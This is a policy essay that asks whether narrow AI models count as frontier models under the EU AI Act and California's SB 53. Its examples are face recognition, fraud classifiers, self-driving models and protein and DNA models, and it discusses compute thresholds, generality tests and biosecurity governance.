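Face recognition shows how much damage a narrow model can do. The software converts a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for known people and reports the closest match. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after such a system wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to an image from a shop's security camera. Even a system that wrongly matched only one face in 10,000 would flag about 20 innocent people a day in a station that 200,000 people walked through daily.

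The AI Act regulates face recognition according to its use. Unlocking a phone with a face is "biometric verification", which compares one person with that person's own stored data. Scanning a crowd is "remote biometric identification", which the Act treats far more strictly, though the same model could do both. Police may scan faces live in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding abducted or missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating suspects in certain serious crimes. They need approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can seek it up to 24 hours afterwards. They can't base a decision that harms someone's legal position on the match alone. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras.

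Other rules for high-risk uses will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services. The last of these should include a classifier that a public agency uses to decide whose benefits to stop on suspicion of fraud.

Rules based on use can also leave gaps. The Act as adopted in 2024 lists credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A bank's classifier could therefore freeze an innocent customer's account without counting as high-risk, although data protection law would still give the customer some protection. Narrowing the exception would be simpler than calling the classifier a frontier model, which would do little for that customer.

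### Should danger make up for a lack of generality?

The harder cases are narrow models that could be used to kill many people. A model that only designed pathogens might be more dangerous in that respect than any chatbot, and the drug-discovery experiment that Anderljung and colleagues cite shows that the worry is realistic for chemical weapons. SB 53 would not cover such a model, whatever its training compute. This seems at odds with the Act's purpose, because it defines catastrophic risk partly as expert-level help in creating biological or chemical weapons, and a specialised model could give better help than the general models the Act covers.

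In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that foundation models from smaller companies, and those behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, but it didn't mention narrow models.

The case against defining a frontier model by danger alone, as the American executive order does for hacking, is that general and narrow models call for different precautions. Nobody can list everything a general model might do, so a sensible law makes its developer search for dangers, publish a plan for dealing with them and report serious incidents. SB 53 and the AI Act's rules on systemic risk both work this way. The danger of a model that only designs pathogens is plain from the start, so the law can directly address who may use it, how to protect its weights from theft and whether anyone should build it at all. A duty to search for unknown dangers would add little,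 and a duty to publish safety plans might do some harm by showing criminals where to look.

This argument is convincing as a matter of drafting, but it depends on a second law to cover narrow models. If a legislature excludes those models from its frontier law without regulating them elsewhere, developers of the most dangerous specialised models will have fewer duties than the developer of an ordinary leading chatbot. Until the second law is in place, the legislature might do better to add a short list of dangerous narrow models to the frontier law, much as the UK government did with the scope of its 2023 summit.

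The two groups are also hard to separate when a single field is very wide. A model that could break into any computer would be narrow in subject, but it could attack hospitals, banks and power grids by thousands of different methods. Its developer, like a chatbot's, would have good reason to search for unexpected abilities.

### A general model turned into a classifier

Many classifiers now start as general models. A bank might download a large language model and fine-tune it to label payments as "suspicious" or "normal". It can replace the model's final layer with one that has only two outputs, or keep the original layer and train the model to reply with one of two words. If the bank keeps the original layer, the model may still be able to write code or discuss chemistry when someone changes the instructions, unless the fine-tuning has damaged those abilities. Even if the bank replaces the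 layer, someone with the weights could put the original back and recover some of the model's earlier abilities.

In Europe, the original model remains general-purpose and its developer keeps its duties. The Commission considers the bank a provider of a new general-purpose model only if the bank's changes are significant, and it suggests this means using more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁴, while fine-tuning at 1% of the original compute would take 3 × 10²². If the bank doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk.

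When a developer fine-tunes its own model, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model. A company therefore can't avoid its duties for a leading model by releasing a version that only sorts payments. This rule is sensible while the original model's abilities remain in the weights, but it could be excessive for a version that has lost them.

Under SB 53, the bank's classifier might meet two of the three parts of the foundation-model test. Its training data, including the original pre-training, was broad, and engineers could still adapt it to other tasks. It would fail only on "designed for generality of output". If the original model had used more than 10²⁶ operations, that phrase alone would decide whether the classifier was a frontier model, because the Act counts the original training as well as the fine-tuning. Either way, the bank probably would not count as a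 frontier developer, since that definition refers to the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use.

A test based on what a model was designed to do is easy to exploit. A company could lightly fine-tune a leading model, describe it as a payment classifier and release weights that kept nearly all of the original's abilities. The access users have is a better guide. A customer who can only submit payments and receive labels has a narrow tool, whatever model is behind it. Someone who can download the weights has something much closer to the original model, so a regulator should test the released model for the original's abilities before accepting that it is narrow.

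## Is a self-driving model a frontier model?

A driving model has to do much more than a classifier that detects cancer. It must recognise many kinds of object, predict what other road users will do and choose a safe response, several times a second. Some of the newest driving models are also large and began as general-purpose models. But almost all their output concerns driving, so whether they count as frontier models depends mostly on how strictly a definition of frontier AI requires generality.

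### From sensors to a planned path

A self-driving system repeats a short cycle. Cameras record the scene. Some cars also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and radar, which tracks speed and works in heavy rain. Software interprets these readings, predicts how other road users will move and plans a path for the next few seconds. A controller then turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration.

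The planned path is usually a list of future positions. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that predicts 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair consists of an acceleration, a, and a curvature, κ, which is how sharply the car turns per metre travelled. Simple physics then gives the car's speed, v, and heading, θ, after each time step, Δt:

new v = v + a × Δt

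new θ = θ + κ × v × Δt + ½ × κ × a × Δt²

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at 2 metres per second squared in a bend with a radius of 50 metres (a curvature of 0.02). After a tenth of a second, its speed is 9.8 metres per second and its heading has changed by 0.0198 radians, or just over one degree. Nvidia's researchers first had the model predict positions directly, but noise in the sensor data often disrupted training.

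### Modules, single networks and language

Older self-driving systems divide the work among separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, explains that this makes each module easier to debug but limits the information that passes between them. For example, if engineers designed the perception module to pass on only a pedestrian's position and speed, the planner cannot take into account that she is looking at her phone.

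An end-to-end network is a single model that turns sensor readings into a path for the car. Developers can train it on recordings of human driving. The network takes the footage up to a certain moment and outputs a path, and training reduces the gap between that path and the one the human drove. Training adjusts every part of the network, so the part that interprets images learns to keep whatever helps the part that plans. The drawback is that engineers find it harder to work out why the car made a mistake.

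Tesla has switched from modules to an end-to-end network. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that modules were much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

Vision-language-action models add language to this design. In Alpamayo-R1, an encoder converts camera images into tokens. A vision-language model takes these tokens, the car's recent motion and any text instructions, and generates a short explanation of what the car should do and why. A smaller diffusion model then produces the path. On difficult cases, adding the explanation improved planning accuracy by up to 12% over a version that produced only a path. But *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that generating tokens one by one, as the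 model does to write its explanation, took 78.5% of its running time.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that combines elements of all these designs. A fast encoder merges camera, lidar and radar readings. A slower vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, helps with rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and plans the car's path. Waymo can train the whole model end to end, but the model also outputs explicit representations of objects and lanes. A separate safety system on the car uses this kind of information to check each proposed path.

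Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a pure end-to-end network is too hard to inspect and that vision-language models are too slow to control a car directly. Waymo has an interest in defending its design, but the claim about speed is consistent with the timing measurements for Alpamayo.

### What the developers have published

Tesla began releasing version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software on 21 November 2026. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the network had grown from about 1 billion parameters to 10 billion (Le Fil IA, *Tesla lance son spectaculaire FSD v15*, 2026). Tesla also says a new vision encoder has made critical interventions 25 times rarer, but the company has not published the underlying data (Faisal, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, 2026).

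Nvidia released Alpamayo 2 Super, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, in August 2026 and gives more detail about the newer model. *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) lists the model's size, its hours of video, more than a billion training images, and about 3.7 million written explanations of driving decisions.

Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, wants one large model it can adapt to many kinds of vehicle. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that building a separate network for each use would overload the company.

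| Model | Parameters | Driving data | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Foundation Model | No public figure | No public total | No public figure |
| EMMA (Waymo research) | Built on Gemini 1.0 Nano-1 | 203,117 hours in the largest dataset | Charted for scaling experiments |
| Tesla FSD v15 | About 10 billion, according to Musk | No public total | No public figure |
| Wayve's driving model | No public figure | No public figure | No public figure |
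| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | About 115,000 hours | No public figure |

The hours of data are not directly comparable, because Hwang and colleagues took only one training example from each 30-second recording. Their 203,117 hours yielded about 24 million examples.

### The large model and the one in the car

The largest driving models usually run in data centres, not in cars. Waymo trains large "teacher" models and distils them into smaller "student" models, because the teachers are too big to run in a moving car. Nvidia (2026) likewise describes the Alpamayo models as teachers that developers can distil for use in vehicles. In one test, Alpamayo 2 Super needed about 70 gigabytes of memory, more than the 64 gigabytes in the Nvidia computer intended for the car.

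Tesla's cars have even less memory. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) reports that a planned upgrade will double the total to 64 gigabytes, which implies 32 today. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 10 at one byte. A model with a trillion parameters would need 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter.

A compute threshold would therefore be more likely to cover the teacher than the student, although only the student drives the car. That might make sense if the concern were that someone would steal or repurpose the teacher. To address crashes, regulators need to test the student, along with the sensors and safety checks around it.

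### Scale, capability and generality

Nothing in the published figures shows that a driving model has exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. For Alpamayo 2 Super, a rough calculation suggests that its driving training was far smaller. If each of a billion images became 160 tokens, as in an example from the Alpamayo-R1 paper, one pass through them with the model's 32-billion-parameter backbone would take:

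6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²² FLOP

Even if this estimate is too low by a factor of 100, the true figure would still be below 10²⁵. But the estimate leaves out the compute used to train the general model that Nvidia started from, which California's law would count.

Tesla could plausibly train a driving model with much more compute. Converge Digest reports that the company lists two computing clusters, with capacity equivalent to more than 100,000 and 130,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the chip speed in the European Commission's worked example, the two together could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. But Tesla hasn't disclosed how much of this capacity it uses for any one model, so outsiders cannot tell whether its driving model is close to the threshold.

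The capability test is harder to apply because there is no common scale for comparing driving models with chatbots. Even the perplexity that Hwang and colleagues measured for EMMA's driving can't be compared with a chatbot's.

General models can compete with driving models on written tests. On Nvidia's benchmark for reasoning about unusual road scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, according to Nvidia. On LingoQA, another test of reasoning about driving, Alpamayo came first among 37 models with 79.2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 64.1 and GPT-4o with 56.0. The first result is more relevant to the frontier because GPT-5.5 is the newest of the three general models. Neither test shows that a chatbot could drive, since driving also requires reacting in time, and a two-second delay can make a good answer of little use.

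Nvidia calls Alpamayo 2 Super a "Frontier Open Model" for robotaxis. The label is reasonable for a model that leads its field, but the laws in California and the EU also require breadth.

Driving models are broader than their single purpose suggests. Nvidia's researchers sorted driving into 15 kinds of decision, including yielding, changing lanes and pulling over. Hwang and colleagues trained a version of EMMA to plan paths, find objects, map lanes and notice blocked roads, and it matched or beat models trained for only one of these tasks. They called it a "generalist", by which they meant a model that does many tasks within driving. These skills would not help it with unrelated work, such as translating a contract or designing a protein.

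Alpamayo is harder to classify because it writes text. It would probably meet the Commission's working rule for general-purpose models, while a network that produced only a path would not. But if Alpamayo can write only about driving, it should not count as general-purpose either, just as the Commission excludes a model that only transcribes speech. Nvidia's published tests all concern driving, so they do not show how much of its original general ability the model has kept.

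### Driving models made from general ones

EMMA is a Gemini model that Waymo fine-tuned to drive. It receives camera footage, a navigation command such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, and writes its planned path as coordinates in ordinary text. Alpamayo is also built on an existing vision-language model. According to *OOM-Free Alpamayo*, the backbone of the 10-billion-parameter version is Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

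General training helps with driving. On a public test that measures how far a planned path strays from the one a human drove, EMMA's average error was 0.37 metres when it started from random weights and 0.32 metres when it started from Gemini. Further training on Waymo's own driving data reduced the error to 0.29 metres. Because the test uses recorded drives, it doesn't show what would have happened if the car had followed its own plan.

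But a driving model isn't a frontier model just because it was built from a well-known one. "Built on Gemini" could mean that a driving model was derived from Google's best model or from its smallest. EMMA started from Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, which was the smallest model in Google's first Gemini family and was well behind the leading models of its day.

If Google fine-tuned its best Gemini model to drive, the original would still be a frontier model. The driving version would be one too if it could still write exploits or plan experiments when someone changed its instructions. A student model distilled from the driving version would be much less likely to qualify, since it would be far smaller and would have learned only from driving examples.

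Access matters here too, as it does with the bank's payment classifier. A Waymo passenger can do little more than choose a destination, whereas anyone who accepts the licence can download Alpamayo 2 Super and retrain it. Even so, someone who wanted a general model would do better to download one than to retrain one that Nvidia had specialised for driving.

These models also show why "large language model" is a poor guide to how general a model is. EMMA counts as a language model by almost any definition, since it predicts text one token at a time, but that text is used to steer a car. Another Waymo model, MotionLM, treats vehicle movements as words and paths as sentences. Its architecture resembles a language model's, as Vanhoucke points out in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, but it handles no human language. If the frontier included only language models, a much larger EMMA might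 qualify while an equally capable driving model built like MotionLM would not.

### Crashes and the regulators who respond to them

The main danger from a driving model is a crash. Each crash usually harms people in one place, and crashes happen often enough for investigators to compare the model's crash rate with that of human drivers. By Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026.

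That is strong evidence about ordinary injuries, though the result depends partly on how Waymo chose the human drivers for comparison. It is weaker evidence about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so even human drivers would have had only a few deaths over that distance.

A good average can also hide a specific weakness. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions"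 into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Earlier in the year, the company had also had to halt its freeway rides in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) notes that the ban applied to driverless testing as well as the public service, but the cars could still run on city streets.

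The department had power over the company's permits and evidence of a specific fault, and it acted within six days of the Route 101 incident. It did not need to know how many parameters the model had or whether it was general-purpose. Regulators of the leading general models have a much harder job, because the harms they fear most may be very rare and hard to trace to a model, and might spread across the world before anyone could react.

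### Should driving models count?

The best reason to count self-driving models as frontier models is that one model can control a whole fleet. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes independently, but cars with the same software can repeat the same mistake. Three cars entering one closure looks like a small example. The consequences could be far worse if a faulty update or a hijacked update system affected every car at once. About 4 million Teslas have the company's older self-driving computer, according to Le Fil IA. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that its supervised driving software needs an active driver. That limits the danger but would not remove it if many cars swerved in the same second.

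Driving models could therefore cause harm on a scale that frontier laws are meant to prevent. But the remedies are specific to vehicles: secure update systems, gradual releases and a way to stop the fleet. A law that made Waymo test whether its driving model could help someone build a biological weapon would add work without making roads safer. Vehicle regulators also look at the whole car, including the safety system that can reject the model's plan. They may need stronger powers over software updates, but a legislature can grant these without classifying driving models as frontier models.

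I think the case against counting today's driving models as frontier models is stronger, even for one that exceeded a compute threshold. The answer could be different for robots. According to the notes to Elluswamy's June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Tesla is adapting the model behind its driving software for its humanoid robot, Optimus. Version 15 of the driving software already shares its vision encoder with Optimus. Sharing an encoder does not by itself make a model general, because an encoder only interprets images, and a system that can recognise a cup may be unable to wash it.

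Nvidia has kept its products more separate, and says that Alpamayo and its GR00T robot models share no components. But the backbone of Alpamayo-R1 was trained on material about robotics, healthcare, manufacturing and logistics as well as driving. A general model of the physical world, like this backbone, is more likely to become a frontier model than the driving model built from it.

A robot model would have a strong claim to be called a frontier model if it could follow unfamiliar instructions across unrelated jobs, such as cooking, repairing machines and running laboratory equipment, and do them about as well as the best models available. A robot that could do delicate laboratory work might also supply the practical skill that a would-be weapon maker lacked, a risk that a self-driving car does not pose however well it drives. Developers should test for this ability before release, whether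 the robot takes instructions in words or learns by watching a person.

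## Are protein and DNA models frontier models?

Scientists use models trained on proteins and DNA to decide what to make in the laboratory. These models are far smaller than the leading language models, and most can do nothing outside biology. But some are the best in the world at their tasks, and governments worry that they could help someone make a biological weapon. This combination makes them hard to classify under any definition of frontier AI.

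### From a sequence to a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists can write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years, and by 2021 scientists had worked out the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts the shape from the letters.

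AlphaFold 2, the version they described, works in several steps:

1. Ordinary search software looks through databases for related proteins, often from other species, and lines them up with the target. If two positions far apart in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The software also looks for known structures of similar proteins.
2. The network builds one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of positions in the target. It updates both tables in 48 successive blocks and passes information between them. Some of the updates work on groups of three positions, because the distances have to be geometrically possible. If A is 5 units from B, and B is 6 from C, then A can't be more than 11 from C.
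3. A second part of the network treats each amino acid as a loose rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them until they form a structure.
4. The network feeds its result back in and repeats the process, then estimates how far to trust each part of the answer.

AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from known structures, with training reducing the gap between predicted and real atom positions. The team also hid some of the amino acids in the aligned sequences and had the network restore them, much as some language models learn from text. They used a first version of the model to predict about 350,000 more structures, then trained a new version on both real and predicted structures.

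In 2020 the team entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a blind test on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

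*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) extended the method to proteins bound to DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 relies less on the table of related sequences. It also replaces the loose rigid pieces with diffusion, which starts with atoms in random positions and removes the noise step by step. This works for almost any kind of molecule without special rules for each.

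AlphaFold 3 did substantially better than strong specialised methods in all but one of the categories the team tested. But its use of diffusion made it prone to generating neat structures for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. The team reduced this error by training it on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model. It also still predicts a single static shape for molecules that move. AlphaFold 3 is broader than its predecessor, but all its output is of one kind, predictions of molecular structure.

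### Models that write new sequences

AlphaFold predicts the structure of a given sequence. Other models can propose sequences that don't exist in nature. Two of the best known are ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, and Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, Nvidia and several universities.

Protein and DNA models learn much as language models do. The ESM models, for example, are trained to fill in hidden amino acids. According to the Latent Space podcast episode *ESM*, they also learned facts about structure and function that nobody had shown them, and they got better at this as the developers used more compute. ESM3 handles structure and function as well as sequence, so a scientist can specify part of a protein and the model fills in the rest.

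Evo 2 predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) calls it a "biological foundation model" and says it was trained on 9 trillion base pairs. Nvidia says that the model's design is a hybrid based on convolutions, not a plain transformer, and that this makes it faster to train.

A model that predicts DNA can also judge mutations. Researchers compare the probability it gives to a sequence with and without the change:

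score = ln P(changed sequence) − ln P(original sequence)

If the changed sequence is one-thousandth as likely as the original, the score is about −6.9. A strongly negative score suggests that such changes have rarely survived evolution, so a doctor might examine that variant more closely in a patient's genome. The same training therefore gives Evo 2 two different uses, and developers can adapt it for more.

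Some newer models don't fit neatly into either group. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, by Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, describes a Google DeepMind model that takes a million letters of DNA and a cell type and predicts how active the genes will be in that cell type, but doesn't write DNA. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub released ESMC, a language model for proteins, together with ESMFold2, which predicts structures (Biohub, 2026). Biohub calls the whole release a "world model of protein biology" and says that binding proteins designed with it worked in laboratory experiments.

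### How small the best biological models are

Jumper and colleagues didn't publish a compute total for AlphaFold 2, but they gave enough detail to estimate one. They trained it on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. Each chip has two cores and a peak speed of 123 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI's *Estimation* says that large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of peak speed. At 40%, the calculation is:

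64 × (1.23 × 10¹⁴) × (9.5 × 10⁵ seconds) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

GPT-3, a language model from the same year as the CASP14 test, took about 100 times as much training compute. The estimate for the protein model covers one training run, and the team trained several versions, so the whole project used more. Even ten times the estimate would be 0.03% of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The sequence models are much larger. EvolutionaryScale reported 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for ESM3. For the largest version of Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, the usual rule of thumb gives:

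6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

EDEN, a DNA model, appears to be the largest protein or DNA model released in 2026 with published figures. It has 28 billion parameters and was trained on 9.7 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers by six gives about 1.6 × 10²⁴ training operations, but that rule was made for transformers and is only a rough guide here. Drug companies may have bigger models that they have not described.

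| Model | Main job | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts protein structures | About 3 × 10²¹ | 0.003% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Models and generates proteins | About 6 × 10²³ | 0.6% |
| ESM3 | Generates proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 1% |
| EDEN | Generates DNA | About 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6% |
| Evo 2 | Models and generates DNA | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.2% |
| Grok 4 (for comparison) | General-purpose | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 500% |

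Biological models don't seem to be catching up with general language models in compute. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest protein and DNA language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, compared with about fivefold for leading general language models. The estimate for biological models ranges from 2.0 to 6.0, so the gap may not be widening, but closing it soon would take very fast growth.

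*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that small models trained on modest amounts of data "can set a capability frontier". AlphaFold 2 is a very clear example. It led its field by a wide margin with far less compute than any legal threshold for frontier models requires. Much of its advantage came from a design that suited the problem and from the decades of laboratory work that produced the protein structures it learned from.

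### The separate line for biology

Executive Order 14110 seems to have been written with this problem in mind. Its general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but it set a lower one of 10²³ for any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", with the same reporting duties for developers above either threshold. The order didn't explain the lower number, but presumably it was meant to cover biological models, since every existing one fell below the general threshold.

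In February 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* counted one model that appeared to exceed the lower threshold, a protein model with 100 billion parameters called xTrimoPGLM-100B. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimated its training compute at six times the threshold and found more than a dozen other models within a factor of ten of the threshold. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap built xTrimoPGLM, but the order's reporting duties were aimed at American companies. In June 2024, the American company EvolutionaryScale exceeded the threshold by a factor of about ten with ESM3.

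AlphaFold 2's training compute was about one-thirtieth of the reporting threshold. The threshold therefore covered large sequence models, but the developer of AlphaFold 2, the most successful biological model, would not have had to report it.

The word "primarily" left another gap. Epoch AI cites Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10²³ operations on data that included biological data. Because most of its data was text, the lower threshold probably didn't apply. According to Epoch AI, a general model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could include every known protein sequence, around 7 billion, in its training data and still not be subject to the reporting requirement. It might well be more capable in biology than a smaller model that was subject to it.

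Such mixtures are no longer unusual. Hugging Face's *Carbon-X* page lists a downloadable 15-billion-parameter model tagged "English", "conversational" and "dna". The listing also names Qwen3, a family of language models. To say what such a model was "primarily" trained on, a regulator would first have to decide whether to count tokens, documents or training time.

Heim and Koessler's condition for a separate threshold, that more compute reliably brings more risk, looks doubtful in biology. Epoch AI judged in a later survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, that progress depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse.

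President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended both the general and the biological thresholds. Evo 2 came out the following month. As of December 2026, no rule in force in the United States or the European Union appears to have replaced the biological threshold. SB 53 and the 2026 executive order don't have one, and neither do the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, although the AI Act allows for one. The Joint Research Centre's *Biological AI models* (2026), a study of 480 models by the Commission's scientists, was still identifying "key policy considerations" in August.

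American policy has moved towards controlling experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a July 2026 policy that bars federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible) and sets up risk-based oversight of other work in the life sciences. These rules could apply to a laboratory that tested a model's designs, but they don't require the model's developer to report the model.

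### What is known about the danger

The evidence is thin, but it suggests a more limited danger than the phrase "AI-designed pandemic" implies. The US National Academies concluded in March 2025 that biological models of the time could help design relatively simple things, such as individual molecules, but that none could design a new virus from scratch, partly because suitable data were lacking. They also stressed that a design is harmless until somebody makes it, which takes skill, equipment and much trial and error.

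Part of that assessment was soon out of date. Later the same year, scientists at Arc Institute and Stanford reported using models from the Evo family to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. These viruses can't infect people, and the result doesn't show that a model could design one that does. But it suggests that a judgement about what these models can't do may need revising within months.

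Protein and DNA models probably help experts most, since a beginner could do little with a protein sequence. But experts also have other methods, and it's hard to say how much a model adds to them. Nobody can responsibly run the decisive experiment, which would have skilled people attempt something dangerous with and without the model, so researchers have to rely on harmless substitutes and expert opinion.

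Developers are generally reassuring about the risks of these models. John Jumper told Fortune (2024) that Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs had consulted more than 50 experts before releasing AlphaFold 3 and concluded that its benefits far outweighed any added risk of biological weapons. At first, the companies also let outsiders use it only through a website, without access to the model itself. The companies' conclusion is plausible for a model that predicts structures, though they had an obvious interest in reaching it.

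Few other developers report having looked. Epoch AI's survey covers 1,196 models, mostly released since September 2024. Here is what it found about their safety work:

| Practice | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Tests for risky abilities before release | 2.3% |
| Any documented safeguard, all models | 3.2% |
| Any documented safeguard, frontier language models | 95% |
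| Any documented safeguard, other biological models | 1.4% |

These figures are less alarming than they look, because many of the models do tasks such as predicting whether a drug will bind to its target, and a university group may reasonably see no need for a formal risk assessment. Epoch AI also points out that a documented safeguard does not prove that a model is safe. Still, the last two rows show that developers of general models now routinely check for biological dangers, whereas developers of specialised models rarely do, including some whose models might warrant it. About 58% of the models come with public code for running them, and just 3.8% are available only through a controlled interface, so in most cases nobody could withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous.

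### When a general model runs the tools

A general language model can let scientists use specialised models without knowing how to install or operate them. Suppose a scientist asks an AI agent for a protein that binds to a molecule found on cancer cells. The agent can write the code to run a design model, pass the results to a structure predictor, discard the poor candidates and explain the rest in plain English.

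In May, the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported that coding agents had matured in ways that "lower barriers to computational biology". It described progress in the biological tools as steady but incremental. If that's right, the larger change in 2026 has been in who can use the tools. Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos 5 trained a strong specialist model with little human input suggests that general models will also build more of these tools.

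Testing either model alone is therefore misleading. A language model might do poorly on a written question about protein design but well when it has the right software, and a beginner might be unable to use that software without the language model. A threshold applied to one model at a time could miss both. Under Executive Order 14110, a language model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a protein model trained with 10²² FLOP would each have been below the threshold for its type, regardless of what they could do together.

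For the leading general models, the remedy is fairly simple. Existing laws already require their developers to look for serious risks, and they should do so by testing the models with access to biological software. If a model can operate the software well, its refusals and monitoring will also protect against some misuse of that software. These safeguards won't affect an expert who runs the software directly, or someone who uses an older open language model whose developer has no legal duty to look for serious risks.

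### Frontier models, a separate category, or neither?

In everyday speech, people reasonably call the best biological models "frontier" models. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* anniversary post describes the model as a "frontier DNA language model", and Epoch AI uses the word for the largest models of each biological type. Here "frontier" refers to the frontier of a field, as it does when Nvidia uses the word for its driving model.

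There is also a serious argument for calling these models frontier models in law. Other people build on Evo 2 and the ESM models. In Epoch AI's survey, 253 of the 1,196 models were adapted from an existing model, 58 of them from ESM-2, the predecessor of ESM3. A developer can't foresee everything that others will build on its model, which is one of the main reasons for putting special duties on the developers of general models.

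Even so, "frontier model" seems the wrong legal category for protein and DNA models. They can do many tasks within biology but almost none outside it, so they fail the generality tests for much the same reason that driving models do. Dropping generality and keeping a compute threshold wouldn't work either. The threshold would have to fall to about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to include AlphaFold 2. A training run of that size would cost around $3,000 at the chip speed in the European Commission's worked example and the rental price that Heim and Koessler used. A law with that threshold would cover many university projects and practically every commercial chatbot.

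A separate category for biological models avoids covering the chatbots, but it still needs a test for which models belong in it. Compute is a poor choice here too. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) argued that controls on compute were impractical for these models because they needed so little of it. At the same prices, training a model at the old threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cost about $100,000, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. A better test would use the model's training data and abilities. For example, a law could cover models trained on detailed data about pathogens that infect people, and models that reach a set score on a test of risky abilities. Their developers would have to assess the risk before release and, in the worst cases, restrict access to vetted users.

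Such a category would be small, since models that predict the properties of pathogens are a minor group in Epoch AI's survey, where protein engineering and small-molecule design make up nearly half. The advantage is that most biological models would have no new duties. But the tests would be hard to write, regulators would need to keep some of the details secret, and university groups would need help to run the tests.

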